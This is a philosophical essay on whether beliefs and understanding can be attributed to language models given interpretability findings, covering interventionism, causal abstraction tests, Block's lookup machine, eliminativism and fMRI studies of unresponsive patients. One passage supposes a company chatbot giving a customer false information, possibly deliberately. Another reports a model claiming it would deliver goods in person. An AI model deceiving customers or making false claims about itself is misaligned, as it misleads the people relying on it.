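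Daniel Weiskopf replied in the same year that psychological models can explain on their own. On one such model, people classify a new object by comparing it with examples they remember. We can use it to predict how they would classify the object if they had seen other examples or paid more attention to its shape. We expect an explanation to answer questions like these, and we can answer them here without mentioning neurons. The model's stages may not even correspond to separate parts of the brain, since the same neurons could be involved in both remembering and comparing. In that case, adding neural detail would produce a different model rather than fill in gaps in this one.

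Part of this dispute is about the word "mechanism". Williams and colleagues say that no level is inherently more mechanistic than another, and that no single way of dividing a system into parts is right for every purpose. If so, a psychological model whose stages actually affect one another as described already describes a high-level mechanism. Piccinini and Craver would still want to know what the stages consist of. The missing details matter to the explanation only if they would change the model's predictions, which one can investigate case by case.

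### Does the physical cause leave the mental one any work?

Jaegwon Kim raised a more radical worry, which he set out in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) among other places. Take the woman who walks to the fridge because she wants a drink. Kim's exclusion argument would run as follows:

1. Her desire isn't identical with any physical state, since other states could realise it, but at the moment some state of her brain does.
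2. Her walking is a physical event. If a physical event has a cause at all, it has a sufficient physical cause, which in this case is the state of her brain.
3. Events don't routinely have two separate sufficient causes, like a man hit by two assassins' bullets at the same instant.
4. So her brain state made her walk, and her desire had no work left to do.

Kim took the argument as a reason to give up the first premise and reduce mental states to physical ones, if necessary separately for each kind of creature. He didn't conclude that people never act on their desires. But anyone who keeps the premise because of multiple realisation still has to explain how mental states can cause behaviour. The same argument applies to chatbots. The activations are sufficient to produce the answer "Amsterdam", so the chatbot's knowledge seems to play no part in causing it.

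James Woodward's reply, in *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms* (2008), depends on a different idea of what a cause is. On the interventionist view, calling something a cause means saying what would happen if one changed it. *Explanatory autonomy* (Woodward 2018) gives the minimal condition. $X$ causes $Y$ in certain background circumstances if and only if some intervention that changes $X$ from one value, $x_1$, to another, $x_2$, would change $Y$.

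A standard example is a pigeon that has learned to peck at red targets and pecks at a scarlet one. The target's being scarlet and its being red both satisfy the condition for causing the peck, because changing the target to green would have removed both properties and stopped the pecking. So scarlet and red don't compete to be the cause. But citing red is more informative, since the pigeon would have pecked at crimson as well. Woodward calls this virtue *proportionality*. A causal claim has it to the extent that it captures the conditions under which the effect varies.

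The woman's desire and her brain state both count as causes in the same way. Without the desire, she would have stayed on the sofa. She would still have gone to the fridge if a slightly different pattern of firing had realised the same desire, so the exact pattern, like the exact shade of red, was not necessary for the effect.

Michael Baumgartner objected that this breaks interventionism's own rules. To find out whether the desire makes a difference, one has to change it without also changing the outcome by some other route. But changing the desire also changes the brain state that realises it, and that brain state affects what she does. Woodward answered in 2015 that an experimenter has to control for independent causes, such as the smell of coffee from the kitchen, but that it makes no sense to hold fixed the brain state that realises the desire being changed. We still say that a cash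 register's total affects the receipt, even though one can't change the total without changing some wheel or transistor.

Kim could still say that he was asking what *brings about* the woman's movement, and that making a difference to it isn't the same thing. This is where the two sides really disagree, and the pigeon example doesn't settle it. But the user and the engineer want to know how the chatbot would behave under other conditions, and for that they need to know what makes a difference to its behavior.

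Another objection is that interventionism doesn't favour the right level of explanation. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that interventionism's criteria lead either to low-level explanations or to ones so high-level that they are nearly vacuous. Few explanations are more proportional than "The pigeon saw something that makes it peck", yet it is almost uninformative. Woodward concedes that his earlier formulation of proportionality was inadequate and offers a new one.

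Franklin-Hall also argues that fundamental physics answers every question a higher-level explanation answers, and more. Woodward replies that an explanation has to show how one thing depends on another, and that being able to derive the answer in principle isn't enough. In the mid-1950s, Richard Feynman said he didn't understand why superconductivity occurred, although he had helped to create the theory that describes how electrons behave. He lacked an account of what superconductivity depends on, which Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer later supplied.

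This reply is weaker for language models than for brains or metals, because an engineer with the weights can calculate what the network will do with any prompt. But each calculation covers only one prompt, and she still has to work out what the network's responses have in common.

### When the details stop mattering

The woman's firing pattern illustrates what Woodward calls *conditional irrelevance*. The lower-level details do matter to the effect, because most changes to her brain would change what she does. But once the higher-level variable has a certain value, it makes no further difference which realiser is present. If $H(l)$ is the higher-level value that a lower-level state $l$ realises, and $E$ is the effect, then in a deterministic system the condition is:

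$$\text{if } H(l) = H(l'), \text{ then } E(\text{do } L = l) = E(\text{do } L = l')$$

Here "do $L = l$" means that someone intervenes to put the system in state $l$.

The AI travel assistant has to get its user to a meeting in The Hague at nine. The user could have written the time as "nine o'clock", "09:00" or "9 in the morning", and each wording would have produced a different activation pattern. Suppose all of these patterns realise the belief that the meeting starts at nine, and the assistant books the 7:50 whichever pattern is present. Then the belief explains the booking, and the engineer can't improve the explanation by saying which pattern was present. If one of the patterns makes the assistant book the 8:20 instead, the belief no longer explains the booking by itself.

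Philosophers and statisticians often use total cholesterol as an example of a high-level description that fails by omitting necessary detail. In a simplified version, the total is the sum of LDL, which is associated with a higher risk of heart disease, and HDL, which is associated with a lower one. Two people can have the same total but different risks, so a doctor who knows only the total has to find out how much of each it includes.

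Conditional irrelevance can hold for one effect and fail for another. The pattern that "09:00" produces may not affect which train the assistant books but still affect whether its confirmation says "09:00" or "nine". Conditional irrelevance can also be partial. *Autonomy generalised*, which develops Woodward's idea, allows that some lower-level details matter to an effect even given the higher-level facts, while others don't.

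So mechanistic detail adds to the explanation of a particular effect exactly where conditional irrelevance fails. Where it holds, the user's explanation of the booking isn't missing anything the engineer could supply. Her work can still be useful, because she may want to know how the assistant came to have the belief, and it might take her experiments to establish that the details don't matter. This also gives a way to decide between Piccinini and Craver's view and Weiskopf's. A psychological model is a sketch for effects that vary with its realisers, but it is complete for effects that don't.

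Woodward thinks talk of levels is just a way of making local claims about conditional independence. If he is right, defending the attribution of a belief requires showing that the activations are irrelevant given the belief, and it isn't enough to point out that the attribution belongs to a different level from the activations.

### Matching interventions

The theory of causal abstraction turns this into a test for whole explanations. One starts with two causal models of the same system. The detailed model $\mathcal{L}$ might have a variable for every neuron in a network, and the simpler model $\mathcal{H}$ might have one for each step of an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the two with a pair of translations. One of them, $\tau$, turns states of the detailed model into states of the simpler one, and the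 other, $\omega$, does the same for interventions. The condition is that

$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that has a translation. On the left, one intervenes in the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, one translates the intervention first, makes it in the algorithm and runs that. The results have to be the same.

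Conditional irrelevance follows from this. If two interventions $i$ and $i'$ in the network have the same translation, the right-hand side is the same for both, so the left-hand side must be too. The interventions may leave the network in different states, but those states have the same translation.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain how to test this with a network that adds three numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$, each from 0 to 9. The hypothesis is that it first computes the subtotal $x+y$ at some location inside the network and then adds $z$. The test takes two inputs:

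1. Run the network on the *base* input (1, 2, 3). It answers 6.
2. Run it on the *source* input (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at the location where the subtotal should be. If the hypothesis is right, they stand for 9.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the activations at that location with the recorded ones.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's. Setting the subtotal to 9 and leaving $z$ at 3 gives 12, so the network should answer 12 as well.

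This is an *interchange intervention*. An answer of 12 would be striking, since it is the correct sum for neither input, but it wouldn't show that the subtotal is $x+y$. Each number in this source is 3 larger than the corresponding number in the base, so swapping in the sum of *any* two of them raises the answer by 6. The table compares this source with (4, 7, 5), for which the three possible subtotals give different answers.

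| What the location holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| $x+y$ | 12 | 14 |
| $y+z$ | 12 | 13 |
| $x+z$ | 12 | 11 |
| $x$ only | 9 | 9 |
| The total, or all three numbers | 15 | 16 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |

This is why Geiger and Lu's test requires a match for every pair of inputs, of which there are a million here, as well as a corresponding test for the location that holds $z$. Perfect matches are rare in networks trained on complicated tasks, so researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy*:

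$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{number of swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output}}{\text{number of swaps}}$$

A network can answer every input correctly and still disagree with an algorithm for the same task when internal values are swapped between inputs. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) compares a network that takes two true-or-false inputs with an algorithm that has two intermediate variables. The inputs have four possible combinations, which make 16 ordered pairs of base and source. Each pair allows one swap per variable, for a total of 32. The network answers all four combinations correctly but disagrees with the algorithm after six of the swaps, so its accuracy on the swaps is 26/32, or 81.25%. Further training that targeted the swaps raised this to 100% without changing the network's behaviour on the four combinations.

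That example separates two senses in which a mental and a mechanistic explanation might both hold. In the weaker sense, they only have to predict the same behaviour, which is enough for anyone who attributes beliefs purely for prediction. In the stronger sense, the states in the mental explanation also have to affect behaviour and one another in the way it describes.

The engineer could also run the stronger test on the travel assistant. She would use a base conversation about a nine o'clock meeting in The Hague and a source conversation about a ten o'clock meeting in Utrecht. In the base conversation, she would replace whatever is supposed to realise the assistant's belief about the starting time with its counterpart from the source. The assistant should then treat the 8:50 train to The Hague as early enough and keep The Hague as the destination. If it starts looking for trains to Utrecht,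 she has swapped more than a belief about the time. If nothing changes, she has probably looked in the wrong place, or the assistant has no separate state that plays this role.

### Finding variables that no neuron holds

So far, the subtotal has had a set of neurons to itself. Trained networks usually spread information about several variables over the same neurons. Suppose two neurons carry both the subtotal $s$ and the third number $z$ in the following way:

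$$h_1 = s + 2z, \qquad h_2 = 2s - z, \qquad \text{output} = \frac{3h_1 + h_2}{5}$$

The output always equals $s+z$, so the network adds correctly. The activations are 9 and 3 for the base input (1, 2, 3), and 21 and 12 for the source input (4, 5, 6). The algorithm predicts an output of 12 when the base input's $s = 3$ is replaced with the source input's $s = 9$. Swapping only the first neuron's activation gives 13.2, and swapping only the second's gives 7.8. If we instead solve the equations for $s$ and $z$, replace $s$, and convert back, both activations are 15 and the output is 12, as predicted.

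The conversion here is a linear change of coordinates. A similar change helped researchers interpret a network trained to decide whether the relation within one pair of objects (same or different) matched the relation within another. The natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, researchers couldn't match the algorithm's variables with sets of neurons, but succeeded after rotating the space of activations in a layer. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) extends interchange intervention accuracy to such rotated coordinates.

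This supports one of Weiskopf's points, that a step in a high-level explanation can have a definite causal role without neurons dedicated to it. Piccinini and Craver could reply that a direction in activation space is still a component of the network, though a less obvious one.

### When everything matches everything

Once one may change coordinates, it matters which changes are allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction at all, a network that solves a task matches *every* algorithm for that task, on five assumptions:

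1. One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always lead to different activations.
3. In every layer, there is some setting of the activations that would produce each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have a place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

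The proof works because the translation can do the algorithm's computation itself. The activations identify the input, so the translation can calculate the subtotal and write it into one of the new coordinates, while the spare coordinates hold the remaining information. When an experimenter changes the subtotal, the conversion back only has to find activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm would give, and such activations exist by the third assumption. A network that had memorised all 1,000 sums of three digits would therefore count equally well as computing $x+y$ first or as computing $y+z$ first.

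Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments, some of them on networks that the theorem doesn't cover because they can't do the task. They used Pythia, a family of small language models, and sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The model has to name the recipient. With a flexible non-linear translation, untrained models with random weights reached 100% accuracy in the interchange test. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only after the model was fully trained, and their accuracy tracked the model's actual performance much more closely.

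One remedy is to restrict the translation, usually to linear functions. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to weigh a better match against a more complicated translation. The restriction isn't foolproof. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even linear translations can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) found a perfect match that reveals little. It tested the hypothesis that a layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model, already holds the total of three numbers. The hypothesis scored perfectly in every layer, including early ones where the numbers were still separate, presumably because replacing all three numbers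 has the same effect as replacing their total.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even if the match needs a very contrived translation, because an experimenter can use the match to control the network. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation, because we usually want to predict what a system will do in new cases, and a contrived translation is unlikely to help with that. For instance, if a child compares shapes and faces by the natural algorithm, she should also be able to compare shapes and arrows, provided she can tell up from down.

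Sutter and colleagues found some support for this in their experiments. The flexible translations worked on new test examples of the same kind, but failed when the test sentences contained only names that weren't in the examples used to fit them. An engineer who claims to have found the assistant's belief about the starting time should therefore test her translation on times, cities and phrasings that she didn't use to find it.

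## When facts about the mechanism count against an attribution

Suppose the engineer tries her swaps everywhere in the network and never finds a separate state for the travel assistant's belief about the starting time, although the assistant keeps booking the right trains. She could conclude that the assistant has no such belief, or that having the belief doesn't require a separate state. Philosophers argued about this choice long before language models existed, often using imaginary machines.

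### The machine that looks up its answers

The best-known of these machines comes from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which attacks the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. It was already a standard objection to behaviourism that a good enough actor could fake pain. But it is hard to see how anything could perfectly fake intelligence without being intelligent, and Block designed his machine to do that.

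Block imagines a machine whose programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which the machine's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence of that conversation. After the user's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine would pass any one-hour test, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

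The list would be absurdly long. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible strings of 100 words is

$$10{,}000^{100} = (10^4)^{100} = 10^{400}$$

The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms, about the same as the number of possible 20-word strings. Most strings are nonsense, but even if only one 100-word string in $10^{100}$ were a sensible conversation, the programmers would have to store $10^{300}$ of them. Block also describes a smaller machine that stores a single reply to each thing the user might say, so the number of entries depends only on the user's words. If she types 50 of the 100 words, the machine still needs up to $10^{200}$ entries.

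One reply is that nobody will ever meet a machine that passes the Turing test by memorizing responses. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Stuart Shieber calculated how long a test such a machine could pass, given the physical limits on storing and communicating information. His later paper, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), gives the answer as no more than a few seconds.

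Block anticipated this kind of reply. He says the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents are defining intelligence, and one conceivable counterexample refutes a definition. But van Dijk and colleagues are explaining what justifies people in attributing mental states to the things they deal with, rather than defining intelligence, and nobody will deal with this machine. They could also treat a long, sensible conversation as evidence about the mechanism, since it rules out retrieval from a complete list. Shieber similarly argues that a Turing test can itself reveal whether a system meets the extra conditions critics place on intelligence.

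Dennett proposed such a condition when he commented on Block's paper at a conference in 1978. On his amended view, an intelligent system has to respond sensibly without a search in which every additional step multiplies the work. Block answers that this concedes his point, because the condition concerns what happens inside the system. He also finds the condition ambiguous. If a system has to avoid this growth in work altogether, people might not count as intelligent, since our brains may only postpone it for long enough. If postponing it is enough, a cleverly compressed lookup machine might count too.

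A pragmatist can also accept the example and keep the attribution. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, quotes Dennett as embracing "the broadest liberalism" even though it conflicts with a few stubborn intuitions. Dennett's criterion for real patterns seems to support this reply. The list of conversations is astronomically long, but a short description of Aunt Bertha's beliefs, wishes and habits would let an observer predict much of what is in it. Block denies that the machine is intelligent because its processing is extremely simple, though he admits that he can't say much about the "richness" it lacks. He can't rest his case on the objection that the beliefs are only echoes of the programmers', because he says that a machine that arose by cosmic accident, without any programmers, would be just as unintelligent.

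Another of Block's examples is more helpful for thinking about real systems. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with black against the first and white against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his other game, then copies the second grandmaster's reply back to the first, and so on, so that the two are playing each other. Someone who takes Jones for a genius will expect strong moves and see them. Once she learns how he does it, she will expect him to lose the next time he has only one opponent. The fact about the mechanism counts against the attribution because it changes what she predicts Jones will do, which is a reason any pragmatist can accept.

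Language models aren't lookup tables in Block's sense. According to Millière and Buckner, they memorise some training text word for word, but their capacity for this is limited, and they also produce text that isn't in the training data. An engineer may therefore find something like retrieval behind some answers but not others.

### If no belief has a place of its own

Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued in 1990 that a discovery about the brain could show that people have no beliefs either. The view that beliefs and desires don't exist is called eliminativism, and their argument for it is conditional:

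1. Everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate states with definite contents, each of which can act on its own. Ramsey and colleagues call this *propositional modularity*.
2. Some neural networks store all their information across the same weights, so that no part of the network stores one proposition rather than another.
3. If human memory works like these networks, nothing in people's heads fits the description in the first premise.
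4. In that case, there are no beliefs.

They support the first premise with a story about Alice, who wants to send some e-mail and believes she can do so from her office. She also wants to talk to her research assistant and believes he is at the office. Either desire, together with the matching belief, would be enough to make her go. According to everyday psychology, she may still have gone only because of the e-mail, so her beliefs seem to count as separate causes.

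To support the second premise, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network to judge 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and every answer depended on many of the same weights. They thought it made no sense to ask whether the network's information about fur or its information about paws had produced a particular answer. They then trained a second network on the same sentences plus one more. Both networks "knew" that dogs have fur, but they could find no common feature of the two networks' units and weights that would explain this.

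Some philosophers reject the first premise. People explained one another's actions by their beliefs long before anyone had a theory of how brains store information. A dispositionalist could say that the explanation of Alice's trip only describes what she would have done in other circumstances. But Alice is a difficult case for this reply because she would have gone to see her assistant even without an e-mail to send, so her going to the office doesn't depend on either reason alone. The dispositionalist has to look for finer differences, such as what she does first when she arrives. If there are none, he has to say that there is no fact about which reason moved her. Ramsey and colleagues would see this as giving up part of everyday psychology.

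Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) argue in *What is folk psychology?* that the term "folk psychology" is ambiguous. It can mean the views about the mind implicit in ordinary talk, or the knowledge inside people's heads that lets them predict one another. If it means the second, examples of how people talk about Alice aren't enough to establish the first premise. That would require finding out how people make their predictions.

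The second premise doesn't follow from storage being spread out. The earlier example of two neurons that shared two variables showed that a network can have separate states without separate parts for them. But that example concerned activations, whereas Ramsey and colleagues were concerned with what a network stores in its weights. To answer them, an engineer would have to change one stored fact in the weights and show that related facts stay the same.

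Even if the first three steps are right, the conclusion may not follow. Astronomers still believed in planets after they gave up Ptolemy's theory of them, but when chemists gave up the theory that had introduced phlogiston, they stopped believing in phlogiston too. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* makes a similar point about tables and chairs, which exist whether or not our everyday account of them is correct. Ramsey and colleagues' argument works only if beliefs are more like phlogiston than like planets. A pragmatist will point out that people could still predict Alice's movements from her beliefs as well as before, which isn't true of predictions based on phlogiston.

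### Whether a belief needs an inner state

Ramsey notes in *Belief and cognitive architecture* that Jerry Fodor also tied the existence of beliefs to the design of the mind, but hoped for the opposite result. Fodor held that a belief is a relation to an inner representation that has parts, like a sentence, and that causes other thoughts and actions. Such parts can be recombined, which would explain why anyone who can think that Jerry loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Jerry. In 1988, he and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks either can't explain this ability or explain it only by implementing a system of symbols. For Fodor, then, if an engineer showed that a chatbot has no representations with recombinable parts, that would show it has no beliefs, however well it answers questions.

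The evidence so far doesn't clearly favour either side. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which language models kept track of which attribute belongs to which person by adding a kind of identifying vector to the activations for both. This keeps "Ann lives in Rome and Bob lives in Oslo" from being confused with the reverse. The mechanism looks like a way of combining parts, but Millière and Buckner say it is still debated whether it amounts to a language of thought.

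Other representationalists set stricter conditions for belief. Shevlin reports that Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum (2018) treat several features of human psychology as essential to it. People acquire beliefs automatically, they find evidence against them unpleasant, and beliefs tend to get stronger when left alone. Language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

Shevlin thinks that whether a difference in mechanism counts against an attribution depends on what one is trying to explain. The light-sensitive cells in vertebrate eyes work differently from those in insect eyes. A biologist who studies vertebrate vision should include how the vertebrate cells work in her account, but one who studies vision in animals generally needs a more abstract account that covers both. Similarly, a feature might be essential to human belief but not to whatever humans and language models have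 in common. Shevlin leaves open whether they have anything scientifically interesting in common.

Dispositionalists don't require an inner state with the content of the belief. Eric Schwitzgebel, for example, holds that people believe something to the extent that they fit the stereotype of someone who believes it. Someone who believes the museum is open will set off for it, say so when asked and feel surprised to find the door locked. People who fit the stereotype only partly are in between believing and not believing. On this account, the engineer's failure to find a separate state wouldn't by itself count against attributing the belief about the starting time to the assistant. But the stereotype includes feelings as well as actions, so a chatbot that acted exactly like a believer but felt nothing would fit it only partly.

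Dennett's favourite example against Fodor was a chess programmer's remark that a rival's program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark described the program's play accurately and was useful to its opponents, but nothing in the program expressed this rule. The habit resulted from other things the program did. Fodor replied that a system has to represent the contents of its thoughts, such as the position on the board, but that he had never required it to represent the rules it follows.

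After this reply, the disagreement is about which attributions describe contents and which describe habits. "It believes the meeting is at nine" seems to describe a content that the assistant has to combine with the timetable. "It thinks users prefer to arrive early" could just describe how it chooses trains. If the engineer searches for both contents and finds neither, a Fodorian should withdraw the first attribution but may keep the second as a loose way of speaking.

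### "It only predicts tokens"

Some critics think we already know enough about how language models work to rule out belief. In 2022, Shanahan held that belief in the full sense requires a capacity to distinguish truth from falsehood, and he denied that a bare model can be sensitive to truth. He compared such a model to an encyclopaedia. Both contain knowledge, but saying that Wikipedia "knew" something would be a figure of speech.

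Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that a training goal doesn't determine how a system achieves it. An investor may care only about profit and still have beliefs about companies, because those beliefs help her make money. Similarly, most texts that name the Dutch capital name the right city, so tracking the truth should help a model predict them. Levinstein and Herrmann don't claim that models actually track the truth. They cite work on evolution and learning which shows that accurate beliefs, or beliefs of any kind, don't help in every environment. They conclude that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

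Their reply shows that we can't infer from a model's training that it lacks beliefs. But a critic can still propose that the model represents only what people write, which isn't always true, since this is what directly helps it predict text. To test this, an engineer would have to look at topics on which many people are wrong and find out whether the model has separate states for "this is true" and "people say this". If it had only the second, Shanahan's description would fit it rather well.

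Shevlin discusses a more general argument, which he calls the architectural redundancy argument: we can completely describe a language model as an algorithm, so there is nothing left for beliefs to explain. He answers it using Marr's levels of analysis. If the argument worked, a complete neuroscience would also show that people have no beliefs.

Shevlin takes a different argument more seriously. Models learn from enormous amounts of text in which people talk about their feelings, so we should expect a model to talk about feelings whether or not it has any, and its reports are therefore poor evidence. He mentions an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending-machine business in the company's offices. The model announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Facts about training undermine such statements as evidence, but they don't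 show that the model has no mental states. They also count less against attributions based on what a model does than against those based on what it says about itself.

Shevlin adds that mental concepts differ in how much they imply about mechanisms. He calls a concept *deep* if it applies only to systems that work in a certain way, and *shallow* if it applies largely regardless of how a system works. Mental imagery is a deep concept. Around 4% of people report having little or no mental imagery, a condition called aphantasia. Many of them can still judge whether two drawings show the same object from different angles, a task that most people solve by imagining the object turning. They are slower at it but more accurate, and seem to use the brain's visual networks less. We say that they do the task without imagery, not that they have an unusual kind of it.

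A finding about mechanism can be what Shevlin calls a "spoiler" for an attribution that performance seemed to support. The example also relies on what people with aphantasia tell us. They say they see no images, and we might interpret the brain scans differently if they said they did. Shevlin thinks pain and nausea are deep concepts too, while belief and desire are relatively shallow. If he is right, a chatbot's lack of anything like a human nervous system is a good reason to doubt that it feels sick, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it believes Amsterdam is the Dutch capital. Fodor would disagree, because he thinks belief is also deep.

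### Understanding in three tiers

If training doesn't settle how a model works, one has to look inside and decide what to count as understanding. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts or aspects are connected. They distinguish three tiers:

- *Conceptual understanding*: the model links different descriptions of the same thing. For example, researchers found a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input names it, describes it in another language or shows a picture of it.
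- *State-of-the-world understanding*: the model connects such concepts into facts, for example that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
- *Principled understanding*: the model has a compact procedure that unifies many facts, so it no longer has to memorise them one by one.

The third tier is the furthest from Block's machine. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 how a small network came to add numbers "modulo 113", which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 plus 20 gives 7. There are $113^2 = 12{,}769$ such sums. They trained the network on about 30% of them, or roughly 3,800. For a long time it did well only on these, as a table of stored answers would. With further training it began to get the remaining sums right as well, a change known as *grokking*. When they examined the network, they found that it was treating the numbers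 as angles and combining them with the help of identities such as

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/113$. Adding 113 to a number then turns its angle by whole circles, which leaves the answer unchanged.

The early and late networks gave the same answers on the training sums. Their different mechanisms led to different answers on the other 9,000 or so. Block's machine is hard for pragmatists to deal with because he stipulates that its table is complete, so the test can't include a new input on which it would fail. Real systems that rely on memory have gaps, so people can use a mechanistic finding to predict where mistakes are likely.

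Beckmann and Queloz think that a model can use a sophisticated mechanism for one task and a memorised phrase or crude shortcut for another, or even several of these side by side, so they don't place language models as a whole on one tier. If a chatbot has memorised common sums, the engineer might withdraw the claim that it understands addition but still say that it knows the Dutch capital. Someone who thinks that understanding requires consciousness or contact with the world won't accept the three tiers as kinds of understanding, but could still use them to predict where the chatbot will fail.

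### Which finding would change whose mind

The table lists what each position would take as a reason to withdraw an attribution of belief, intelligence or understanding.

| Position | Mechanistic finding that counts against the attribution |
|---|---|
| Block | The system retrieves stored replies or does something equally simple |
| Fodor | It has no inner representations with parts that it can recombine |
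| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum | Its states don't form, persist and resist evidence as human beliefs do |
| Ramsey and colleagues | It stores all its information together, so no belief could act on its own |
| Beckmann and Queloz | It does the task in question from memory or by a shortcut |
| Shevlin | For deep concepts, the required kind of process is missing; for shallow ones, little would count |
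| Schwitzgebel | None by itself, but a finding can be evidence that the system lacks the right dispositions |
| Dennett | One that reveals that the attribution predicts badly |
| Shanahan in 2022 | None is needed, because a bare model can't compare its words with the world |
| Van Dijk and colleagues | One that makes the attribution less useful to the people who make it |

Van Dijk and colleagues could treat any of these findings as relevant, but only if it changes what is useful, which has some odd results. Take the earlier case in which the chatbot names the Dutch capital correctly only if the question has one exact wording. If the user always uses that wording and never hears about the engineer's discovery, the attribution remains just as useful to her. Dennett could say that she is already making a mistake, because the attribution wrongly predicts correct answers to other wordings. Judged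 only by usefulness, the attribution is fine until she rephrases the question or talks to the engineer.

A finding can also matter without changing any prediction. Suppose two widows are each comforted by the thought that the chatbot imitating her husband cares about her. An engineer explains to one of them how it produces its replies. The explanation doesn't change how well she can predict the replies, but the thought no longer comforts her. Her attribution is no longer justified, while the other widow's still is, although the two chatbots are identical. Van Dijk and colleagues can accept this, because they aren't saying whether either chatbot really cares. But then they can't tell the second widow that the engineer's evidence is about her chatbot too and that she should consider it.

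The problem is more serious when people with different interests need a single answer. Shevlin points out that ethical and legal concepts often depend on intentions, and that people may have to decide whether a chatbot was deliberately deceiving someone. Suppose a company's chatbot has given a customer false information. It suits the company to say that the chatbot believed what it wrote, while the customer would benefit from saying that the chatbot knew the information was false. Since each attribution is useful to one side, a court can't choose between them on the basis of usefulness, and it might well order an examination of the activations.

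Van Dijk and colleagues could reply that the court is a community with its own goal of reaching a fair verdict. But an attribution serves that goal only if it is accurate, so the court would still have to ask what the chatbot believed. They could instead count only usefulness for prediction, including in situations that haven't come up yet. The engineer's discovery about wording would then count against the attribution before the user noticed anything. This would be a better account, but it is very close to Dennett's, and it gives up Rorty's idea that a community needs no justification beyond its own goals.

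## What brain activity has added to attributions in people and animals

Doctors have long faced a question like the court's when families ask whether a patient who can't speak or move after a brain injury understands what people say. Movement used to be the only reliable sign of understanding (*Can she hear me?*, 2026), but brain scans can now provide another. Neuroscientists have also used brain activity to give mice what they call a false memory, and to decide when to stimulate the brain of a woman with depression. In all these cases, people were already attributing mental states from behaviour.

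### Imagining tennis

In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues reported on a young woman in a vegetative state, awake at times but showing no sign of awareness. They put her in an fMRI scanner, which measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, and asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking through her home, or to relax. Her brain activity depended on the instruction and resembled that of healthy volunteers who followed the same instructions. Owen and colleagues concluded that she was conscious and had decided to cooperate.

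A doctor who says "squeeze my hand" assumes that a patient who understands and wants to cooperate will squeeze it. Owen and colleagues reasoned in the same way, but asked the woman to imagine playing tennis, which she could do without moving. They needed the volunteers to learn what brain activity to expect when someone imagines this. Apart from that, they were taking the intentional stance, and the scan changed their view of her because they read the activity as an answer to a request. They hadn't found the neurons that realise awareness, and their argument didn't require them to.

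*Comment on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* (Greenberg, 2007) questioned this reading. Greenberg suggested that the last word of each instruction could have triggered the activity, since words can activate the brains of people who are clearly unconscious. He proposed testing the patient with "Sharleen was playing tennis", which isn't an instruction, and with "Imagine visiting the rooms in your home after playing tennis", which asks her to imagine the rooms but ends with tennis. Nachev and Husain (2007), in a comment with the same title, pointed out that even if imagining tennis always produces a certain pattern, the pattern may also occur without it. They also saw no evidence that she had made a decision. If the scan had shown nothing, they argued, Owen and colleagues would have concluded that she was unaware, not that she had refused.

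A later study provided better evidence for one patient. In *Willful modulation of brain activity in disorders of consciousness* (2010), Martin Monti and colleagues tested 54 patients, five of whom could do the imagery tasks. Doctors had diagnosed two of the five as vegetative and three as minimally conscious, meaning they showed inconsistent but reproducible signs of awareness. One patient could also answer yes-or-no questions about his life, using one kind of imagery for "yes" and the other for "no".

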